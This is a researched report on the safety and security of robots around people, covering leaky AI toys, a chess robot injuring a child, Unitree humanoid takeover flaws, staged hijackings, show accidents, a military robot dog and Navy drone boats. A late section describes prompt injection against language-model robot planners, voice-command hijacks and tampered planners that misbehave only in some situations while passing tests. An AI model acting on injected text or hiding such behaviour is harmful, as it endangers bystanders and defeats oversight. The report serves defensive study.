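The Miko 3 is a small robot that uses AI to talk with children. In early 2026, staff for US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal recorded the data that one of these robots exchanged with its maker, Miko. They found that the company had left what appeared to be all of the robots' spoken replies open to the public. In a letter to the company, the senators put the number of conversations in the thousands, if not tens of thousands, going back to December 2025 (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026).

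The files contained only the robot's half of each conversation, but an answer can reveal a lot about the question. According to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker*, the replies often included names. Miko took the files down after receiving the letter, but other people might already have copied them. The staff did not show that an outsider could call a child through a Miko 3 or control its movements. Miko has a programme that rewards outside researchers for reporting flaws in the robot.

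Bondu, which makes talking stuffed animals, made a similar mistake. HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids* reports that anyone with a Gmail account could use a Bondu website to read records of children's conversations with the toys. Bondu quickly closed the site and said it had found no misuse.

The Mozilla Foundation (2025) commissioned the consultancy 7ASecurity to test ten connected toys, including the Emo desktop robot and the Miko Mini. Axios' *Your kid's holiday toy could be a listening device, report says* (2025) lists the possible attacks, including speaking to a child through a toy on an insecure Wi-Fi network and controlling a toy over Bluetooth from nearby. Axios does not match these attacks to particular toys, so the list is weak evidence about the Emo or the Miko Mini.

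The Eiliko is a palm-sized companion robot from the Chinese company Energize Lab. Its AI runs on the company's servers, which receive the owner's speech and send back a reply. Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats* reports that in 2026 the researcher Sammy Azdoufal found that some of these systems had no authentication. A stranger could replace the robot's AI model, its voice and the instructions that shaped its personality without the owner seeing any sign of the change.

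Azdoufal tested this, with the owner's consent, on a robot belonging to a journalist from The Verge. Clubic's *Un robot jouet IA très mignon épinglé* reports that the robot called the journalist "Martha", said the journalist's parents had died in a car crash, and insisted that a teacher was wrong. A child alone with the robot might believe such statements, especially if it had been friendly for months.

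Energize Lab also held almost 32,000 profiles of children, which its system had compiled from conversations. Owners could not fix the flaws by changing their passwords, and the company had not publicly addressed the findings when Cybernews reported them. Criminals had already broken into one of the company's servers in March 2026. Azdoufal thought the criminals had nearly become able to replace the robots' firmware, but found no evidence that they had replaced it.

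Children also live with robots that were not designed for them. Earlier in 2026, Azdoufal accidentally gained access to thousands of DJI robot vacuums while trying to steer his own with a game controller (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*). Intruders have deliberately used such access against families. The Dallas Express' *7000 DJI Romo Robot Vacuums Hacked* describes an Ecovacs vacuum that made a noise like a broken-up radio signal. Its owner reset it, but it started moving again and shouted racist abuse in front of his 13-year-old son. Security researchers had warned Ecovacs about flaws in its robots months earlier.

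### How the chess robot caught a boy's finger

On 19 July 2022 a robot broke a seven-year-old opponent's finger at the Moscow Open chess tournament, with no attacker involved. Assembly's *How to Conduct a Robot Risk Assessment* describes the robot as a tabletop arm with six joints and a two-finger gripper. The Moscow Chess Federation had rented it for the event, and it was playing three opponents at once.

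The accident happened during a capture. A person can take a piece and replace it with their own in almost one movement, but a robot with a single gripper has to lift the captured piece off the board, then fetch its own piece and put it on the empty square. McGourty reports in *Chess robot breaks boy's finger* that the robot had removed a piece from the square d1 and still had to put its own piece there. The boy forgot this and made his reply on the same square, and his finger got stuck.

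The Washington Times (2022) interprets the video slightly differently, as showing the gripper reaching for the piece the boy had just put down. In both accounts, the arm returned to a square where the boy's hand now was.

It took about 15 seconds to free the finger. The Washington Times mentions two people trying to open the robot's grip, while the Associated Press' *Chess-playing robot breaks child's finger at Moscow event* (2022) reports that four adults rushed in. The boy returned the next day and finished the tournament with his finger in a cast.

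### Did the child move too soon?

Sergei Lazarev, the federation's president, said the boy should have given the robot time to respond but hurried. Another chess official, Sergei Smagin, said the boy had apparently broken the safety rules. In The Moscow Times' *Russian Chess-Playing Robot Breaks Child Prodigy's Finger* (2022), Smagin added that the boy was probably short of time and that this was the robot's first incident in 15 years.

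They were probably right that the boy moved early. That explains why his hand was on the square, but not why the robot was able to break his finger. The design left the arm capable of injuring him and relied on a seven-year-old to wait until it was out of the way.

The game also made it difficult to wait for the robot to finish its move. A player who is short of time has reason to reply quickly, and the robot's turn may appear to be over when its arm carries a captured piece away. The boy was injured even though he was a skilled player, among Moscow's 30 strongest under nine.

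McGourty recounts that Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, played the robot in 2010 and held out his hand to offer a draw when it paused. The robot then continued its move, and Kramnik had to pull his hand away very fast. Its operators therefore had good reason to expect that a player would one day reach in at the wrong moment, even if the robot had gone 15 years without injuring anyone. That record is hard to interpret without knowing how many games the robot had played, particularly against children.

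Safety engineers call such behaviour "reasonably foreseeable misuse". ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of the main international standard on machine design, defines this as use that the designer did not intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide to child safety for people who write standards, adds that children who use a product in an unintended way are not necessarily misusing it. According to the guide, children aged about three to eight may still be impulsive and unpredictable, and supervision might not always prevent an injury.

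Lazarev did not put all the blame on the boy. Angelova and McCluskey (2022), in *Chess-playing robot breaks boy's finger at Moscow tournament*, quote him as saying the operators had apparently "overlooked some flaws". In The Guardian's *Chess robot grabs and breaks finger of seven-year-old opponent* (2022), he said the robot's suppliers would have to think again.

### Safer designs, from strongest to weakest

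Under the ISO draft, designers should first make the machine less dangerous, then add safeguards such as barriers and sensors against the remaining risks, and finally tell users about any danger that is left. The 2010 edition has the same order, according to iTeh Standards' *EN ISO 12100:2010*. The order makes sense because a weak motor always protects everyone, whereas a sensor has to work at the right moment and users have to remember a warning.

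The best protection for the boy would have been a robot too weak to break his finger. IDEC's *How to Reduce Risks*, from a company that sells safety equipment, gives limits on force and speed as examples of the first step. A chess robot needs very little force. Two gripper fingers hold a piece by friction, and each must press with a force of at least

*F* = *mg* / 2*μ*

where *m* is the mass of the piece, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *μ* measures the friction between the finger and the piece. If the piece weighs 50 grams and *μ* is 0.3, *F* is about 0.8 newtons, roughly the weight of an 80-gram object. A real gripper would need several times this force to keep hold of the piece during quick movements, but that would still be only a light pinch. The arm would also have to give way when it met resistance, or it could crush a finger against the board.

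Another option is to detect the hand with a camera or a light curtain, which could have kept the arm away from the board until the boy withdrew his hand. This would have protected Kramnik too. But a sensor can fail or misread what is in front of it. In the 2010 game, Kramnik tricked the robot by placing a pawn between two squares. Hand detection would therefore work best on a robot already too weak to do serious harm.

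The ISO draft puts barriers in the same step as sensors, and a fixed screen may be more reliable than a sensor because it has no software. But both players need to reach the board. The boy could have moved his pieces on a second board, or a screen could have opened only when the arm was parked. Either would have spoiled some of the fun of playing a robot face to face. Barriers are easier to justify when the audience only watches. The OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) records one such case, in which a humanoid performing martial arts at a museum kicked a five-year-old girl in the face.

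A stop button within reach might have shortened the 15 seconds that the child's finger was trapped, though it would not have prevented the first pinch. The button would have had to open the gripper as well as halt the arm, because a robot that froze with its gripper closed would have kept the finger trapped. An open gripper is a good safe state for a chess robot because dropping a piece is harmless. An adult would also have needed to be close to the button, since a frightened child with one hand trapped might not think to press it.

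Instructions are the weakest measure. The boy would have had to think about his next move and also remember a rule about waiting. A light that showed when the arm had finished would have helped a little, because he would not have had to judge this himself, but he would still have had to look at it.

### Why supervision failed in different ways

At the chess tournament, adults were close enough to see the danger, but the game looked ordinary until the gripper closed, and by then they had no time to prevent the injury. Even the team member whose only job was to watch the robot arm near the dancer took about two seconds to press the button.

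With the educational robot, a parent might have had several minutes to intervene but no reason to, because the stranger's call did not go through the parent's account and a child talking to the robot would have sounded normal from the next room. Kaspersky advises parents to supervise playtime closely, which would help, but parents use the calling feature when they are not with the child.

The senators' letter to Miko cites the consumer group PIRG, which found that the parental controls gave misleading information about how much a child was using the robot. Parents could set time limits on the companion phone app but not on the robot itself. PIRG also found that the robot sometimes expressed disappointment, even by shaking, when a user said they had to leave. A parent relying on the app might therefore not know that a child was finding it hard to stop using the robot.

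The ISO/IEC guide would have been useful to the chess robot's designers but much less so to the educational robot's, because it excludes deliberate and psychological harm. The ISO draft has a new clause on cybersecurity, but it covers machinery and defines harm as physical injury or damage to health.

For a robot that takes video calls, the server should connect only callers whom a parent has approved. Call lists and alerts would help, as with the temi, but an intruder who took over the parent's account could switch them off or receive them instead of the parent. The maker should therefore also notify the previous owner whenever the robot's account changes, and require someone to press a button on the robot before the change takes effect. A stranger on a call could tell the child to press the button, so it should come with a warning to ask a parent first.

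## General-purpose humanoids: the Unitree takeovers

Unitree Robotics, a Chinese maker of humanoids and robot dogs, knows much less about who will be near its machines than the suppliers of the chess robot, who knew that its opponents would sit across a board from it. Laboratories and universities buy Unitree's G1 humanoid, which costs about $20,000, and at least one amusement park has used a G1 in a martial arts show. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, have tested its Go2 robot dog. BeyondMachines' *Command Injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree Robots* also mentions military users. Some nursing homes now use humanoids. Humanoid.guide's *Unitree humanoid claims 12.66 m/s sprint and 2 meter jump* reports that Unitree says it had produced about 18,000 two-legged humanoids by August 2026.

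These buyers have little in common, but their robots run much of the same software. NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the US vulnerability catalogue, describes the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids as sharing firmware. This spares Unitree duplicate work, but a single mistake can then affect a police robot, a university's research project and a machine performing for children.

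Being general-purpose also makes a robot's owners harder to warn. The US health department could pass the TUG advisory to hospitals because hospitals were the ones using TUGs. A similar notice to hospitals about the G1 would not reach most of its owners.

Unitree has a long list of known flaws partly because researchers have examined its robots closely. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded Alias Robotics, says researchers focus on Unitree because its robots are affordable and easy to get.

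### Two disclosures, eleven months apart

In September 2025 Andreas Makris, who later found the shared password in the Yarbo mowers, and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a group of flaws known as UniPwn. In August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, disclosed a second group, which he called UniBLEed. Either would have let someone within Bluetooth range gain root access to a Unitree robot. The main history comes from IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, published by an engineering society, and The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026):

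| | UniPwn | UniBLEed |
|---|---|---|
| Robots affected | Go2, B2, G1 and H1 | G1 EDU, a separate version of the G1 |
| First report to Unitree | May 2025 | Around May 2026 |
| Public disclosure | 20 September 2025 | 27 August 2026 |
| Who could get in | Anyone in range who had the shared keys | Anyone in range with a Unitree account, until the July 2026 repair |
| Spread from robot to robot | Described, with no reported test | Tested on two robots in one room |

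Both attacks used the process that connects a new robot to Wi-Fi. The owner's phone sends the robot the local network's name and password over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link.

The robots targeted by UniPwn all used the same built-in keys for encrypted messages, and Makris had published these keys in July 2025. Anyone with the keys could pass the login check. The robot then did not check the Wi-Fi details it received, so an attacker could use them to run commands with root access. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* gives this missing check a severity score of 7.3.

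Makris and Finisterre went public after Unitree stopped replying to them in July. They had dealt with the company before. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports their finding that anyone who found a web service for the older Go1 robot dog could locate the dogs and watch live video from those online. If an owner had not changed the default password, a stranger could also take full control of the dog.

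Makris wondered whether Unitree was adding such weaknesses deliberately or was just careless. A forgotten maintenance tool and a deliberate back door may look the same, so the flaws alone don't show which. A separate concern is the data that the robots send by design. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, describe the G1 as a covert surveillance node. Mayoral-Vilches has reported that Unitree robots stream data to servers in China without telling the owner, and that these data could include sound, images and maps of the surroundings.

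Nine days after the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Until then, Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and switch off Bluetooth, but added that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real", which few police forces or care homes could do. Makris had also tried to warn the Nottinghamshire police before publishing and said they ignored him.

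Laflamme spent about three months on UniBLEed. Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) reports that he reproduced the flaws on four robots, with firmware versions from 1.4.5 to 1.5.2. The robot answered a first Bluetooth message from any nearby device, without pairing. Only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt the robot's secret key, but the service did this for anyone logged in to a Unitree account, without checking whether they owned the robot. With the key, Laflamme could use the Wi-Fi set-up functions, where further errors gave him root access to the computer that controls the motors, camera and speaker.

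He also found a flaw that gave root access over a network connection without a login. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) rates its severity at 8.7. That score isn't directly comparable to UniPwn's 7.3 because the two use different versions of the scale.

### What the first repair missed

INCIBE lists the G1 as vulnerable to UniPwn up to firmware version 1.4.4, and UniBLEed affects it starting with version 1.4.5. This suggests that Unitree changed the robot's Bluetooth protection in 1.4.5, although 1.4.4 may have been the newest version when the UniPwn record appeared.

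The change seems to have fixed the problem of shared keys. UniPwn used keys that were the same on every robot, whereas Laflamme had to recover the key for a particular robot. This was an improvement, because the keys Makris had published would no longer have been enough. But the cloud service now controlled who could get a key, and it never checked whether the robot belonged to the account. The maker of the children's educational robot had made much the same mistake when its server connected calls for anyone who knew a robot's ID.

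Unitree also left weaknesses behind the login. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) again describes Bluetooth set-up without proper authentication and unsafe handling of Wi-Fi details. The programming errors differed from UniPwn's, so Unitree may well have fixed the code Makris and Finisterre reported. But it apparently did not look hard enough for similar mistakes in the same part of the software.

Other findings between the two disclosures support this reading. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) described in February two ways to gain root access to a Go2, which Laflamme had found with a colleague. One worked on version 1.1.11, which is newer than the last Go2 version on INCIBE's UniPwn list. In the same month, NIST's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) recorded that an attacker could alter Unitree's firmware updates and the robots would still trust them. The problem appeared to affect every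 product Unitree was selling. It also makes the robots hard to repair safely, because repairs arrive through the same update process that an attacker could exploit.

A more thorough repair would have limited what the Wi-Fi set-up program could do. The program needs to change network settings, but it doesn't need full control of a computer that moves the legs. The robot could also have accepted set-up messages only for a few minutes after someone pressed a button on its body. A stranger across the room would then have had to touch the robot first, even if the software still had another bug.

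Unitree handled the second report much better. It repaired the cloud service within about two months, and *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Laflamme called the collaboration close to ideal. Unitree paid him $5,000 on 6 August for the two attacks, and Modern Robotics & A.I. puts his total reward at $6,700.

The cloud repair required no action from owners, but it did not remove the flaws in the robot itself. As of 27 August, an attacker could still use an account linked to the robot or a key obtained earlier. A previous user of a rented or second-hand robot who had kept the key might therefore still be able to get in.

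According to Laflamme, Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, which reportedly blocks the attack, but he had not tested it by early December. Owners should install it, though they have no independent confirmation that it works. It is also unclear whether UniBLEed affects Unitree's other models.

### How far the attacks could spread

Security researchers call a flaw "wormable" if one compromised machine can automatically attack the next. Both disclosures used the word, but supported it with different evidence.

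Makris and Finisterre said that a robot infected through UniPwn could search for other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and take them over without any user action. Their published attack only restarted a robot. Spread between robots was a reasonable inference from the shared keys and firmware, but IEEE RAS did not report a test of it.

Laflamme tested whether the attack could spread, and one G1 attacked another in the same room. This shows that the attack can pass between robots, but not how far it would travel. In epidemiology, the reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of new infections that each case causes. An outbreak dies out if *R* is below 1 and can grow if it is above 1. A lone G1 in a school has no other robots to infect, so its *R* is zero. In a warehouse or at a trade fair with dozens of unpatched G1s, *R* could be well above 1 until the worm ran out of robots to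 infect. Touring robots could also carry an infection from one event to another.

Unitree's fix to its cloud service stopped Laflamme's method of spreading the attack, because an infected robot could no longer get a nearby robot's key. None of the published accounts describes the attack spreading among robots belonging to real owners.

Laflamme warned that an intruder with root access could spy through the G1, alter its AI models or turn off collision detection, and pointed out that the robot weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg). He did not report running a robot into anyone.

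### The GEEKCon demonstration

Researchers at the GEEKCon hacking event in Shanghai hijacked a humanoid robot in late 2025 and made it strike something. Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025) reports that they took over the internet-connected robot just by talking to it. They exploited a flaw in its AI agent, the program that interprets speech and decides what the robot should do.

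The first robot then compromised a second, offline robot in less than three minutes. On the researchers' command, a hijacked robot walked up to a mannequin and punched it to the ground. Fanatical Futurist says the attack passed between the robots by near-field communication, the technology in contactless bank cards. That normally works over a few centimetres, so the robots would have had to be almost touching. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* mentions only short-range wireless signals.

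The demonstration shows that keeping a robot off the internet is not enough to secure it if it still accepts messages from nearby machines. The demonstration was staged, so it is weak evidence of how often such an attack would succeed.

*Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai Global, describes a similar takeover. Qu Shipei of the security company Darknavy took control of a Unitree humanoid in about a minute, in front of a Yicai reporter. The light on the robot's head turned from blue to red, it stopped responding to its controller, and it rushed towards the reporter swinging its fist. Qu's colleague explained that their method bypassed the official controller and operated the motors directly. Staff who relied on that controller would therefore have been unable to use it to stop the robot.

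The colour of the light was a useful warning only to someone who knew what it meant. The same team had also taken control of a robot dog from Deep Robotics, another Chinese company, in an hour.

### Accidents at public shows

In 2026 humanoids also hurt people with no sign of an attacker. On 3 February a robot about 1.6 metres tall was performing in a shopping centre in Chengdu when it moved towards the crowd. An older man stepped back to avoid it, but the people behind him left him no room. He and the robot collided and both fell. Sing Tao Headline's *机械人成都商场表演酿意外* (2026) reports that he had bruising and soon left hospital.

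The cause remains uncertain. Sing Tao Headline reports the robot left its planned path, but the company that staged the show denied any fault in its program. Both could be true if, for example, someone steered the robot badly or the program could not react to a crowd. The Asia Business Daily's *'넘어지고 부딪히고' 中휴머노이드 로봇* (2026) adds that nobody had disclosed who made the robot, which makes it hard for outsiders to look for the same problem elsewhere. The lack of a barrier is better established. A rope a few metres from the robot would have given the man space to retreat.

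A few months later, a G1 in a clown wig kicked a small boy in the stomach at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang. This was separate from the accident in which a humanoid kicked a girl at a museum. Lim (2026) reports in The Asia Business Daily article *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* that the boy had leaned in close while the robot was performing a spinning kick. He was not seriously hurt. His mother complained that staff were slow to react, according to a Shanghai Daily report quoted in NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*.

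The robot may have performed the kick as planned. If so, the fault lay in the design of the show, which let a child come within reach of a machine that could not detect him. Corriere Toscano's *Cina, robot colpisce un bambino con un calcio nello stomaco* mentions online claims that a staff member was controlling the robot remotely, but no official had confirmed this. An operator would have had a chance to stop the kick, so whether there was one affects who was responsible.

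Lim puts the force of a G1's kick at about 100 newtons and compares it to the impact of a 10 kg object. But 100 newtons is what a 10 kg object weighs when it is resting on something. The average force of a blow is roughly

*F* = *mv* / *t*

where *m* is the effective mass of the moving leg, *v* is its speed and *t* is the time it takes to stop. If a leg with an effective mass of 2 kg hit someone at 5 metres per second and stopped in 0.02 seconds, the average force would be 500 newtons. These are illustrative values, not measurements of a G1, but they show why one figure for force says little about how badly a kick could injure a child.

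The chess robot could have done its job with a grip too weak to break a finger, but a humanoid is harder to make safe because its legs must be strong enough to hold it up. At a martial arts show, keeping people at a distance therefore protects them much better than limiting the robot's force.

In another incident, Lim reports, a G1 dancing at a festival in March injured a child with its swinging arm. In the same month, a 70-year-old woman went to hospital after noticing a G1 standing behind her. Geo News' *Robot 'arrested' in China after terrifying elderly woman* (2026) reports that the robot had not touched her and that, according to police, it was waiting for the path to clear. A fright can be dangerous for a frail person, and a collision sensor would not have detected a problem.

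These cases do not give an accident rate. Videos of robots kicking children attract far more attention than uneventful shows, and nobody has published the number of performances.

### A robot that staff had to hold down

At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, a humanoid fell on its back during a demonstration and began thrashing its arms and legs. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* reports that several engineers tried to restrain it and struggled to turn it off. The Vietnamese newspaper Báo Lâm Đồng's *Sự cố robot hình người mất kiểm soát quẫy đạp liên tục* also reports that staff held it down instead of using an emergency stop.

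Video shows the fall and the struggle. RIA Novosti's *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу* (2026) cites footage from the Chinese outlet Cnwest. The evidence for the cause is weaker. NDTV and Báo Lâm Đồng attribute the fall to a lost connection with the remote control, but neither quotes the robot's maker or an investigation.

Even if the connection did fail, that explains only how the trouble began. A humanoid should be able to keep its balance without instructions from a person. The thrashing may have come from balance software that kept making large corrections when the robot was no longer on its feet. This is a guess, but a designer could prevent this kind of failure by having the robot detect that it is lying down and relax its joints.

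A humanoid's safe state changes when it falls. While standing, it should keep its balance, but once it is on the floor it can't fall any further, so cutting the power is usually safest. Staff also need a stop control that works without the normal remote connection and that they can reach without putting their hands between the robot's limbs.

Holding the remote control close to the robot can be a problem too. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) describes a September test in which a robot from the Chinese Academy of Sciences kicked the remote out of an engineer's hand. The very short report adds only that the robot seemed to have malfunctioned. If the remote was the engineer's only way to stop the robot, the engineer lost it just when it was needed.

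### When a language model plans the actions

A robot repeating a fixed routine will kick even if a child is in the way, while one that plans its own actions might detect the child and wait. Some developers use a language model for this planning. The user makes a request in ordinary words, the model turns it into a series of steps, such as "go to the kitchen" and "pick up the cup", and other software works out how to move the joints.

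Using a language model to control a robot gives attackers another way to take control. UniPwn and UniBLEed depended on errors in set-up software, but the GEEKCon researchers began by speaking to the robot. A language model may receive the owner's request, a stranger's remark and the text on a poster in the same stream of text, and it can mistake information for an instruction. VicOne's robot dog made this mistake when it raised its fists in response to a flyer. Checking who is logged in does not solve this, because someone else's words can change the robot's plan after the owner has made an innocent request.

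*Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu's talk on Unitree robots, treats the AI agent as one weak point alongside the radio links and cloud services. An attacker can combine them, for instance by using spoken words to get into one robot and a radio link to reach the next.

In 2026, researchers at Binghamton University studied tampering with the robot's planning program itself, which is harder to notice. The commands would come from the robot's own program in the correct format, and each might be within the limits on speed and force. A program that misbehaved only in particular situations could also pass most tests before delivery.

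The Binghamton researchers' defence, PROTEA, checks the plan before the robot carries it out. This is difficult for any checker because harmless steps can add up to a dangerous plan. For example, heating a pan of oil, carrying a pan and putting something on the floor are each normal, but together they could leave hot oil beside the chair of someone who cannot see well.

A checker therefore has to work out what the world will be like after each step. If *s*ₜ is the situation before step *t* and *a*ₜ is the action, it must predict

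*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

and reject the plan if any of the predicted situations is unsafe. The function *f* represents the checker's knowledge of what actions do. The checker will miss the danger if that knowledge is wrong, if it has forgotten that the pan is hot, or if nobody has told it where the person is sitting. It may also fail if it is a language model and the attacker's words mislead it in the same way as the planner.

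False alarms can make even an accurate checker hard to use. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is harmful, and a checker catches 95% of harmful plans but also rejects 5% of safe ones. Among 100,000 plans, it would correctly reject 95 and wrongly reject 4,995, so only about one alarm in 54 would be real. Staff in a busy care home might soon start approving rejected plans without reading them.

It might be more practical to let the robot replace a rejected plan with a safer one on its own, and to ask a person only about actions that could cause serious injury, such as moving hot liquids or lifting someone. The robot would still need protection closer to the motors to stop harmful plans that got through. That protection needs its own security testing, since researchers reported in October 2026 that attackers can exploit the software filters meant to keep humanoids from colliding with things.

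## Uncrewed military vehicles: a robot dog and drone boats

Soldiers and police officers send the Vision 60 robot dog into buildings where someone may be waiting to shoot at them. They steer it from a safe distance using its video feed and other sensors (Steinberg, 2026, *Philly’s Robot Dogs Are Here. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*). The robot weighs 105 pounds (48 kg) and costs about $160,000. It can climb stairs and, with an optional arm, turn doorknobs. In August 2025, police in Pennsylvania used one to ram the back door of a house during a standoff with an armed suspect, and the distraction helped officers get in safely.

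Ghost Robotics, the robot dog's Philadelphia maker, reports in *Robots Are Only Useful If They Live Up To Their Potential* that it has shipped more than 1,000 robots and has more than 25 national security customers. US special operations forces bought an early version by 2018, and Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida later used the robots as guards. Roaten, in *Ghost Robotics unveils new robotic arm for UGV*, lists the US Army, Marine Corps and Air Force as customers but notes that the US military had no formal requirement for such robots. If individual units bought their own, perhaps no single office was responsible for updating them all.

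Other organisations have added weapons to the Vision 60. Taylor (2026) reports in *Armed robotic quadruped to undergo special operations evaluations* that Skyborne Technologies is to deliver 14 armed robots based on it, with 28 weapon payloads, to US Special Operations Command. In May the US military gave the system a limited safety release, which allows troops to evaluate it, including in combat. 方 reports in *中科院秀Ghost機器狗整合進度 AI巡檢偵察、火力追蹤鎖定全包辦* that Taiwan's state weapons institute has shown a version with a remote-controlled gun turret. Even with a 10 kg load, the Vision 60 can move at more than 2.5 metres per second. A collision at that speed would be like one with a small adult jogging, except that the robot's body is aluminium.

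### Three ways to lose supervision

On 27 July 2026 INCIBE published three flaws that Víctor Manuel Charro García, Adrián Campazas Vega and Claudia Álvarez Aparicio had found in version 5.5.0 of the robot's control app. In INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), each flaw affects a different part of the operator's supervision:

| CVE number | CVSS score | Type of flaw | What an attacker could do | What the operator would lose |
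|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-12989 | 8.7 | Administration page without a login | Watch the cameras, move the robot and use its E-stop | Sole authority over the robot |
| CVE-2026-12990 | 7.7 | No proper check on extra sessions | Watch the video and partly control the robot | Knowledge of who else was connected |
| CVE-2026-12991 | 8.7 | No cryptographic protection of the link | Disconnect the operator and keep them out | The ability to take back control |

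Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could use the administration page to control it. Besides the E-stop, the page had commands to play, pause and stop. INCIBE does not explain whether "play" could restart a robot after an emergency stop. If it could, an intruder could have cancelled the operator's stop, much as a remote user could with a Yarbo mower. Requiring a login would have been the obvious fix.

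With the second flaw, an attacker with a modified app could join while the real operator was still connected. The operator would have received no warning and would have continued to see video and steer as usual. An enemy watching the same video could have learnt which rooms the soldiers had checked and where they were likely to go next. If the robot turned slightly by itself, the operator might have blamed loose ground or a slow connection. The app could show every connected session and raise an alarm when a new one starts. Refusing a second session would not be enough, because an intruder who connected first would then keep the real operator out.

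The third flaw would probably have been easier to notice but harder to deal with. Neither the robot nor the app could verify that a message was genuine and unaltered. Someone on the local network could have cut off the operator, sent other commands and blocked every attempt to reconnect. The operator would then have had to reach the robot and stop it by hand, but soldiers send the robot ahead to avoid entering the room themselves.

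Operators may also have no independent view of what the robot is doing. ASIS International's *Robot Dogs Set to Augment U.S. Air Force Base Security* describes a plan at Tyndall to drive the robots from an operations centre with a virtual reality headset. INCIBE does not mention false video, but an attacker who can alter messages on the link might be able to alter the video too. A misleading display can be deadly in a weapon system, as when Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft.

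The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* rates the technological readiness of defences from 1 (a basic idea) to 9 (a system proven in use). Encryption and authentication of communications score 7 to 9, so Ghost Robotics could have protected the link with existing methods. Defences for operators who wear headsets score only 3 to 4.

### Earlier flaws and an unconfirmed repair

INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) had already warned of three other flaws in October 2025. The worst, with a severity score of 9.2, was that the robot's control protocol had neither encryption nor authentication, so an attacker could imitate the operator's tablet and take full control. Operators could connect to the robot by Wi-Fi or a mobile phone network, and INCIBE scored the flaw on the assumption that an attacker need not be nearby. The other two flaws were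 network and USB ports that accepted any device (8.7) and encrypted login details stored in the app (7.0).

The July flaws are somewhat less severe because exploiting them requires access to the local network, but the basic mistake, missing authentication, is the same. The older flaws may have made the newer ones easier to exploit, because the login details in the 2025 app gave access to the robot's Wi-Fi, which an attacker would need to open the administration page. This would have worked only if Ghost Robotics had left those details unchanged. The two advisories cover software versions 0.27.2 and 5.5.0, and INCIBE does not say whether the newer version fixed the earlier flaws.

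INCIBE listed no solution in either advisory. vuln.today's *Vision 60* page labels all three July flaws "patch" and lists a fix from the maker as available for the second-session flaw, but gives no version number. The label may come from the official CVE records, which tag a link to INCIBE's advisory as "patch" even though INCIBE states in the same records that no solution has been reported. NIST's *CVE-2026-12991 Detail* (2026) repeats INCIBE's description and score without an assessment of its own, so it does not show whether a fix exists.

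There is therefore no good public evidence of a fix. Ghost Robotics may have sent one privately to its military customers, but a unit that owns a Vision 60 should ask which version contains the fix and who has tested it.

Nobody is known to have used the flaws in the field. CISA's entries in the CVE records for the administration page and the unprotected link list exploitation as "none". However, CISA made these entries on the day INCIBE published the flaws, which left little time for an attack to become known. An army might also keep such an attack secret, whether it was the attacker or the target.

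The need for local access protects the robot from a criminal in another country, but less so from an enemy inside a building it has just entered. The risk also depends heavily on which radio the robot uses. Ghost Robotics sells the Vision 60 with Wi-Fi and mobile phone connections but also lets customers fit radios from other suppliers. A robot with an encrypted military radio and its Wi-Fi turned off would probably be much less exposed.

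It is also unclear how the flaws affect the armed versions. INCIBE does not mention weapons, and the controls for firing may be separate from those for walking. Skyborne describes its system as having an "operator in the loop", meaning a person stays in control, but this safeguard is useful only if the robot can distinguish the operator's commands from an intruder's.

### Three drone-boat failures in three months

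The US Navy lost control of drone boats in 2025 with no attacker involved. The Navy wanted boats that could move in swarms without human command, which is harder than operating them mostly by remote control, as Ukraine does. Two of the main models were the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a speedboat about 5 metres long made by BlackSea Technologies, and the larger Corsair, made by Saronic. Other companies supplied some of the steering software, so a command could pass through one company's program before reaching another company's engine controls.

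In May the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when they rejected their inputs and automatically idled. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes a Wall Street Journal account of what followed. The motionless boats became a potential hazard to other vessels, and crews worked through the night until 9 a.m. to tow them to shore. The boats relied on Lattice, a program from the defence company Anduril. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but complained in its follow-up report that company representatives had misguided the military.

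On 23 June, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the drone's engine started at about 3:28 p.m. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. Rescuers pulled the captain from the water, and the captain declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the drone had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on" (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

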